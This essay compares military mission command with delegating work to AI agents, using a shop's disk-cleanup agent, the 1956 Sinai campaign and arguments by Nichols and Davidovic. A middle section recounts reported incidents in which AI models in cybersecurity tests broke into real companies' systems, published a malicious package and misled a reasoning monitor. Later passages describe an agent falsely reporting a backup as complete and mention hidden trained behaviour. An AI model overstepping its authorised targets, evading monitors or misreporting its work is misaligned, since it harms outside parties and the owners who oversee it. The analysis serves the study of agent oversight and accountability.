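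The file works less well for knowledge that people don't notice they have. Everyone knows about the audit, so nobody put it in the brief, and nobody would put it in the file either. Officers seem to have this problem with anti-goals, which they rarely write down but their closest colleagues pick up anyway. The owner can't make up for this by writing down everything that comes to mind. Yang and colleagues found that simply adding more requirements to a prompt didn't reliably improve results, because the models had trouble following so many at once and some requirements competed with others.

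A better method is for the agent to list the kinds of file it means to remove, with their sizes and dates, so that the owner can recognise any that matter before it deletes them. The list might include error logs (90 GB), web traffic logs (60 GB) and access logs (50 GB). An owner who would never have thought to write "we are being audited" will probably stop at the access logs. This is easier than approving a whole plan, because the owner only needs to know what the files are for, not how to clear a disk.

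If the owner is asleep, the agent could use one of Miller's fail-safe defaults and move the old logs to cheap storage elsewhere for a month, then delete them only if nobody has asked for them. This would free the same 200 GB at a small cost, and the access logs would still exist when the auditor arrived.

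## How much freedom to give an agent, and who answers for its actions

Suppose the shop's agent still hasn't freed enough space at 1 a.m. and can't wake the owner, so it moves a folder of old product videos to rented storage without being told to. Most owners would be pleased, but they would be furious if it deleted the videos, even though both actions free the same space and serve the same purpose. An agent working alone needs some idea of how far it may go beyond its orders, and somebody has to answer for the result if it goes too far.

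### When a subordinate may depart from an order

Under US Army doctrine, subordinates may depart from an order when the situation has changed, the action serves the higher intent, and there is no time to ask. They have this permission because they may know something their commander doesn't. For example, a captain may discover that the bridge the commander chose is down. But if the captain reports this and the commander replies to stay put, the captain is no longer free to look for a ford.

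Whether the Army's preference for acting when in doubt suits an agent depends on what a delay would cost. Let *p* be the chance that the action is right, *H* the harm if it is wrong, and *D* the cost of waiting for an answer. Acting alone makes sense when

(1 − p) × H < D.

Suppose the agent is 95 per cent sure that a folder contains no payment records, and losing those records would cost the shop $20,000. Deleting the folder has an expected cost of $1,000, while missing one night's backup has an expected cost of perhaps $50, so the agent should wait. If it can instead move the folder to rented storage for $5 and bring it back later, it should go ahead, because a mistake would cost very little.

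In battle, waiting is often dangerous because the enemy uses the time, so the Army has good reason to prefer action. The shop has no enemy to exploit a delay at 1 a.m., so its owner can tell the agent to prefer waiting when an action is hard to undo. The rule's weakness is that the subordinate has to estimate all three numbers, and one who is eager to finish the job may estimate them badly.

### Dayan's brigades in Sinai

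Moshe Dayan, who commanded the Israeli army in its 1956 war with Egypt, gave his subordinates great freedom and wrote frankly about the drawbacks. Analysts of the army's first decades called its system "optional control" and regarded it as a form of mission command, according to *The rise and decline of ‘optional control’ in the IDF*. Eitan Shamir of Bar-Ilan University notes that Dayan particularly emphasized speed.

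Dayan said he could point to the Suez Canal on a map and tell a commander, "There's your target and this is your axis of advance." The commander had 48 hours to get there. He was to keep reporting his progress but not to ask for more men, arms or vehicles, because there were none left to send. An order like this gives an objective, a route and a deadline, but no information about the neighbouring brigades. Dayan could do little to influence the battle once it began because he had handed out all his resources at the start.

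The brigade commanders failed to coordinate their movements, and once a whole brigade watched while two others fought for an objective. Dayan concluded that with so much improvisation and no firm control, the army's "capacity for misadventure" was limitless. Time magazine's review of his *Diary of the Sinai Campaign* mentions an engagement in which the Israelis knocked out eight of their own tanks in five minutes. Freedom wasn't the only cause of such accidents. The tanks had no markings, and Dayan had also caused confusion by delaying mobilisation until the last possible moment to achieve surprise.

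The campaign's best-known act of initiative took place at the Mitla Pass. On 29 October, Israeli aircraft dropped 395 paratroopers near the pass, 45 miles from Suez. The military writer Eric Hammel points out that this reversed the logical order of an attack, because the farthest objective was the first target. The main forces were to wait behind while the government decided whether they should advance.

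Colonel Ariel Sharon drove across the desert with the rest of the paratroop brigade to join them and asked permission to take the pass. The General Staff told him to stay where he was. According to the website Weapons and Warfare, neither he nor his officers knew that the drop was meant to give Britain and France a pretext to intervene, not to conquer anything. Headquarters eventually allowed a patrol, and Sharon sent in two infantry companies, a mortar battery and some tanks. The Egyptians were waiting in the pass. The battle killed 260 Egyptians and 38 Israelis, more than a fifth of the 172 Israeli dead that *Time* counted for the whole war.

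Sharon believed that an approaching Egyptian armoured force would destroy his brigade unless he held the high ground. But Israeli aircraft controlled the sky, so he was in much less danger than he thought. In terms of the rule above, he had badly overestimated the harm that waiting would do. Dayan still defended Sharon's decision to attack without orders and criticised only the head-on tactics.

That was generous, since Sharon had had time to ask and had been told no. But headquarters deserves some of the blame, because nobody had told Sharon the commander's intent, so he couldn't judge whether the attack served it. Although the government had a good reason for secrecy, a commander who has to hide the purpose should set firmer limits to compensate, such as a maximum number of men for the patrol. Likewise, an orchestrator that withholds a user's private reasons from a subagent should give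 the subagent less freedom.

### Tests that were mistakenly online

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems without permission. In August, the company discovered a fourth case, which had happened in January.

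Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model had to break into a machine in a fictional company and retrieve secret information. The prompts told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the exercises. The prompts didn't specify which systems the model could attack. The runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, and nobody intervened.

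It is as if an officer had told the captain that the next village was a training site full of actors, ordered him to find a document hidden there, and given him a map that didn't show where the training area ended. The false statement about the village falls under the "situation" paragraph of an order, and the boundary missing from the map is a constraint.

In one exercise, the fictional company had the same name as a real one. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 failed to reach the simulated target, found the real company and got into its systems, including a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four, the model noted in its written reasoning at some point that the company was real, but it never stopped for that reason. It assumed the company was part of the exercise because it was within reach and had the right name.

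The missing constraint was the main problem here, because Opus 4.7 had recognised that the description was false and carried on anyway. In September, Anthropic reported that the model went ahead significantly less often when it was rerun from points in the middle of these attempts with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. A sentence listing the permitted targets would therefore probably have helped.

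Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed. The package stayed up for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. Early on, the model had written that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then concluded that everything around it was staged, partly because the machines' calendars showed 2026, and it never revisited this conclusion.

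The false description of the situation made that conclusion possible but doesn't fully explain it. When Anthropic edited the record to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but mostly behaved as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Because it treated everything as simulated, it acted as if mistakes could do no harm, so any action looked worthwhile. Leaving the false sentence out of the prompt might not have been enough. The prompt would have needed to state plainly that the internet was real and out of bounds.

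An unreleased research model spent a long time testing whether its internet connection was real and decided that the connection led to a replica of the entire internet. It scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It later noticed that the machine it had entered belonged to an account unrelated to the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and stopped unprompted.

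The false description did the most harm in this case, because the model stopped when it worked out the truth. In July, Anthropic took this as an encouraging sign that more advanced models might respond more appropriately. By September, Anthropic had rerun the episode and found that the model continued the attack on most attempts, so its stopping may have been partly luck.

In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic hasn't yet studied this incident in the same depth. If the summary is right, the agent, unlike a soldier, had no way to report that the job couldn't be done.

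Anthropic also changed its mind about the causes. In July it thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because the models had apparently believed their prompts. In September it said it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed based on what the model said. It now found two faults in the models themselves. One was biased reasoning, a tendency to interpret evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and the other was recklessness, a willingness to keep working on a task even when this could cause harm.

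The later view is better supported because it rests on reruns as well as the models' own words. A separate incident also supports it. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so a misconfigured connection can't explain those actions.

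None of the prompts seems to have explained the purpose of the exercise. If Anthropic had written that it wanted to measure the model's skill against machines built for the test, targeting an outside company would not have served that purpose, whether or not the company was real. Nobody has tested whether stating the purpose would have made a difference. Given how Mythos 5 dealt with contrary evidence, a statement of purpose alone would be a poor safeguard.

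### Limits in the brief and limits on permissions

Cutting the internet connection would have prevented all of the incidents in Anthropic's tests, whatever the prompts said. But both organisations thought the machines were offline, and each assumed the other was making sure of it. A technical limit protects people only if somebody has tested it, and Anthropic lists checks that could have caught the mistake, such as trying every route to the internet before starting and monitoring the logs during the run.

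Anthropic had turned off the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do without them. It later found that Claude Fable 5's filters against cyberattacks would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth, and that the filter on dangerous actions in Claude Code's automatic mode would have blocked two. A monitor that read the models' reasoning for signs of sabotage and reckless behaviour would have missed Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning that nothing was real also misled the monitor.

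An agent can't argue with a restriction on its permissions. Restrictions work best when the owner knows in advance what to forbid and the task never requires it. The shop's agent doesn't need to restart the web server or change the backup's settings, so the owner can withhold permission for both. The payment records are harder to protect, because a lock on the "payments" folder doesn't cover any transactions stored among the old logs. For those, the owner has to rely on the brief and on the agent looking inside a file before deleting it.

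Some limits depend on judgement and can't be written as permissions, such as keeping anything staff still need. The owner can instead restrict the kinds of action the agent may take. An agent that can move files but not delete them will sometimes move the wrong one, but somebody can put it back.

### Nichols and the commander who owns the risk

Nichols (2026), a US Air Force cyber officer, argues in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* that armies should treat agents as subordinates. He objects to the Pentagon's slogan urging its staff to "use" AI, because people use tools but command forces. At home, he runs dozens of agents with a mission to buy underpriced AI hardware before resellers can get it. He gives them an intent and expects them to carry on when they can't reach him.

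In a human chain of command, the commander remains responsible for the mission, but a captain who receives authority also has to answer for how he uses it. Nichols argues that when a commander delegates tasks to AI agents, the responsibility stays entirely with the commander. If an agent creates subagents and gives them tasks that no human wrote, the commander who fielded the agent answers for those too. This is meant to ensure that "no human can hide behind what their agents did".

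Nichols bases trust on a record of specific tasks, because an agent's abilities are more uneven than an officer's usually are. In tests by the evaluator METR, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in all six attempts at a robotics task that takes a person 30 hours, but failed twice at a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. An army can safely assume that a captain who handles a battalion exercise well can also read a map. An agent's success at a hard task doesn't guarantee that it can do easier ones, so it needs separate certification for each kind of mission.

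He proposes a small trial of this, in which about half a dozen officers would each command an agent unit for a year. Each unit would have ten people, including the commander, a lawyer to help set boundaries before missions, a technical officer to certify the agents, and five non-commissioned officers to turn the intent into standards. The rest of the unit would be agents. The units would keep copies of every model version, order and human intervention, and count the tasks that no human had written. They would begin with intelligence and cyber operations and stop short of physical force.

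Nichols reports that a US national security memorandum of June 2026 ordered a rewrite of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, to ensure that autonomous systems "respect the chain of command". He reads this as recognition that the systems are subordinates, since only something that could break a rule can respect it. The phrase may mean something simpler, such as that a weapon must accept orders only from authorised people. The existing directive excludes autonomous cyber capabilities and systems that aren't weapons, so it doesn't cover the agents Nichols wants to start with.

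His experience is weak evidence for how an army should fight because, as he admits, nobody audits him and he loses only his own money when his agents fail. The commander would own the risk even if agents weren't subordinates, since a commander also has to answer for firing a faulty missile. But thinking of an agent as a subordinate encourages people to check its qualifications, state the intent, and record who ordered what, which they tend to skip with software.

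### Davidovic on judgement that no longer decides anything

Davidovic, a philosopher who studies the ethics of AI in war, warns that a commander may answer for a strike without having made the judgements that led to it. Nichols's rule doesn't solve this problem.

Suppose an agent combines intelligence from many sources, and a commander asks it which of several trucks is carrying a hostage. The agent decides which cameras to trust, whether to send another drone, and when it is sure enough to answer. It may discount a sighting because it remembers that trees changed a vehicle's apparent colour last week. It also decides when to ask a human for help. Even if its instructions include a rule about when to ask, a language model has to interpret that rule.

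Davidovic describes this as a transfer of two kinds of authority: the right and power to make morally and legally important choices, and the right and duty to form the beliefs on which those choices rest. International proposals on autonomous weapons call for "context-appropriate human judgment and control", but people disagree about what this requires. As a modest minimum, Davidovic suggests that human judgement should be an important part of the explanation and justification of what happened. This minimum isn't met if an agent's selection of evidence explains why a missile hit one truck rather than another.

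One of the three objections she considers is that people have already exercised judgement while designing and testing the agent. She accepts that a human needn't decide at every step, but thinks that earlier judgement can be too far removed from the outcome to explain it. An agent that sets its own sub-goals and changes its plan according to what it remembers can produce an outcome that neither its developer nor its commander intended.

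Another objection is that people could supervise the agent while it works. Davidovic replies that no person could keep up with so many decisions, so a second AI system would have to supervise the agent, and it too would have to interpret events. People would then be judging whether the second system worked properly, not whether a truck was a lawful target. Anthropic's tests give this reply some support, since Mythos 5's reasoning misled the monitor that read it. But Anthropic also found that its new monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour. Automated supervision may be better at stopping a plainly forbidden act than at detecting a subtle error, such as mistaking one truck for another.

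The remaining objection is that a human still makes the final decision to strike. Davidovic compares this human to a prosecutor who charges an innocent man because a police officer passed on the evidence against him but left out a video that proved his alibi. The officer's omission explains the mistake, even though the prosecutor signed the papers.

The comparison is persuasive, but it also shows that delegation alone isn't the problem. Commanders have always relied on staff officers to decide which reports reach them, and nobody thinks their decisions lack human judgement as a result. The judgement is shared among several people. An investigator can question the police officer who hides the alibi, and a court can punish him, but if an agent leaves out the decisive report, no person may have made that choice.

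Like Davidovic, Nichols wants to keep agents away from lethal force for now. They differ most over intelligence work. Nichols considers it a sensible place to start using agents, while Davidovic argues that it largely determines whom an army will kill. She is right if the results feed directly into targeting, but her concern doesn't apply in the same way to an agent that sorts intelligence for a report on harvests or shipping. The safety of Nichols's pilot units would therefore depend on who reads their work.

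The two arguments also address different reasons for wanting human control. Davidovic lists safety, clear responsibility, human dignity and stable institutions among them. Making the commander answer for the risk helps make responsibility clear, and may improve safety by making commanders careful, but it can't add human judgement to a decision made without it. It is also fair only if the commander knew the agent's record, could limit what it did, and was free to refuse to use it.

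Davidovic argues that these agents can't be used justifiably, but she rejects a ban as unrealistic because armies are already adopting them. She would instead stop treating human approval as the main safeguard where it can't work, develop new ways to test the agents, and build parts of the control software so that no language model interprets them. She would also limit how far human judgement may be from the outcome, depending on why people wanted that judgement. Such a limit is more useful than a signature at the end of the process, though she leaves open where it should be.

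### A subordinate that can't be punished

Armies use punishment for several purposes, and agents have a counterpart for only some of them.

| After a soldier's failure | After an agent's failure |
|---|---|
| Retrain the soldier | The developer retrains the model, or the user rewrites the brief |
| Relieve the soldier of duty | The user withdraws the agent or reduces its permissions |
| Punish the soldier as a warning to others | No direct counterpart, so any deterrent has to act on the people who build and use the agent |
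| Question the soldier about what happened | An investigator reads the agent's reasoning and reruns the task with facts changed |

The US Army tells commanders to support subordinates who make honest mistakes, so commanders need a way to tell honest mistakes from careless ones. They can consider a soldier's character, the testimony of others and the soldier's own explanation. Anthropic's reversal over its three incidents shows that an agent's explanation may be unreliable. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, but further investigation cast doubt on whether this explained its actions. It was more likely to admit possible harm when investigators told it that no outside observer would see its answers.

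However, an investigator can rerun an agent's decision with different information, which no court-martial can do with an officer. Nobody could send Sharon back to the morning of 31 October with one extra fact to find out whether he would still have attacked, but Anthropic could do almost exactly that with its models. The reruns showed that Opus 4.7 responded to questions of authority, and that the research model would not usually make the good decision it had made. Reruns also help in deciding what to fix. If an added sentence changes the agent's behaviour, whoever wrote the brief can fix the problem, but if only overwhelming evidence changes it, the fault is mostly in the model.

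An army also loses a check on unethical orders when its subordinates have no conscience or career to protect. Human subordinates provide that check because they can refuse, according to a thesis that the U.S. Army lists among research on AI and mission command. Models sometimes refuse orders too, and Anthropic's research model abandoned an attack on its own. But a commander can't count on this, because the same model continued attacking in most of the reruns.

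Another paper on the Army's list distinguishes trusting an unreliable system too much from trusting a reliable one too little. Both mistakes are easier to make when the agent can't lose anything by being wrong. A captain who volunteers for a difficult job stakes his reputation on it, so his offer is some evidence that he can do it. An agent's agreement to do a job is weaker evidence, because the agent risks nothing by giving it.

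### Copies with the same fault

As Nichols points out, one soldier's bad day does not affect a thousand others, but a thousand agents may all run on the same model and share its flaws. In a small example, all four runs of Opus 4.7 attacked the same company and recognised that it was real, but none stopped for that reason. If four human captains had been in the same position, one might well have objected.

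Adding more copies of a model as reviewers therefore offers less protection than it seems. Suppose five people each have a one in five chance of missing a dangerous line in an order. If their mistakes are independent, all five will miss it about once in 3,000 orders (0.2⁵ = 0.00032). If five copies of a model have the same chance of missing the line, but misread it for the same reason, all five could miss it in one order out of five. Most real cases will be somewhere in between, because copies vary from run to run and people share habits too.

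Some faults may not appear in ordinary testing. Nichols cites an experiment in which Anthropic trained models to have hidden behaviour, which survived later safety training. Such a flaw could go unnoticed in every copy of a model until the same trigger set it off. He suggests first using agents in operations where the commander can accept failure, and inspecting the model's internal activity for signs of a trigger.

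Shared flaws have one advantage, because a developer who fixes the model fixes every copy. In a simulated version of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time. No army could retrain all its captains that quickly. But 30 per cent is still a lot, and Anthropic is cautious about the comparison because the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation.

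Suppose one of the shop's agents makes a backup fit by leaving out the product photographs and reports success. The owner notices, rejects the work and leaves a stern note in the shared file for the next agent. On Vaid's evidence, the note might do little good, and the next agent could even learn the trick from it. It would probably be safer to keep the episode out of the file and have ordinary software check that the photographs are in the backup.

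### When the developer has also given orders

An agent comes with instructions and trained habits from its developer. Nichols thinks this gives a unit's agents two masters, the unit and the vendor, when "only one can be the commander". If the model runs on a vendor's servers, the enemy can cut the connection, or a dispute over policy or a contract can end the service before any fighting starts. His example is a 2026 order for US federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. He proposes that units run models they control.

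A captain obeys the battalion commander within limits set by law and army regulations, which the commander can't cancel. A developer's rules can set similar limits for an AI agent. They may even replace part of the check that is lost when there is no human subordinate to refuse an order. But the developer is a private company that can change its rules without the commander noticing, whereas army regulations are backed by a legislature or a ministry.

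A commander who owns all the risk therefore owns some that the developer created. A unit that controls the model can reduce this problem but not remove it, since few units could find a flaw that the developer had missed. It would be fairer for each party to answer for what it controls: the developer for the model's tendencies, the product's maker for the powers it gives the agent, and the user for the brief and the decision to rely on the agent.

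Anthropic's incidents didn't test this division of responsibility, because the company had built the models, written the prompts and run the exercises, sharing the work only with Irregular. Anthropic said it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That makes sense for an organisation that wants to repair every fault, but a shop owner can't tell from it what to expect from a developer after an ordinary accident.

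If the shop's agent deletes the payment records and the brief never mentioned them, much of the fault is the owner's. If the brief did mention them and the agent reasoned its way around the rule, more of the fault is the developer's. If the product let the agent delete files it had no reason to touch, the product's maker shares the blame. Customers whose orders have vanished can't be expected to work out who is at fault. Nichols's rule is the right one for them. The shop put the agent to work, so the shop answers first and can take its complaint to the developer afterwards.
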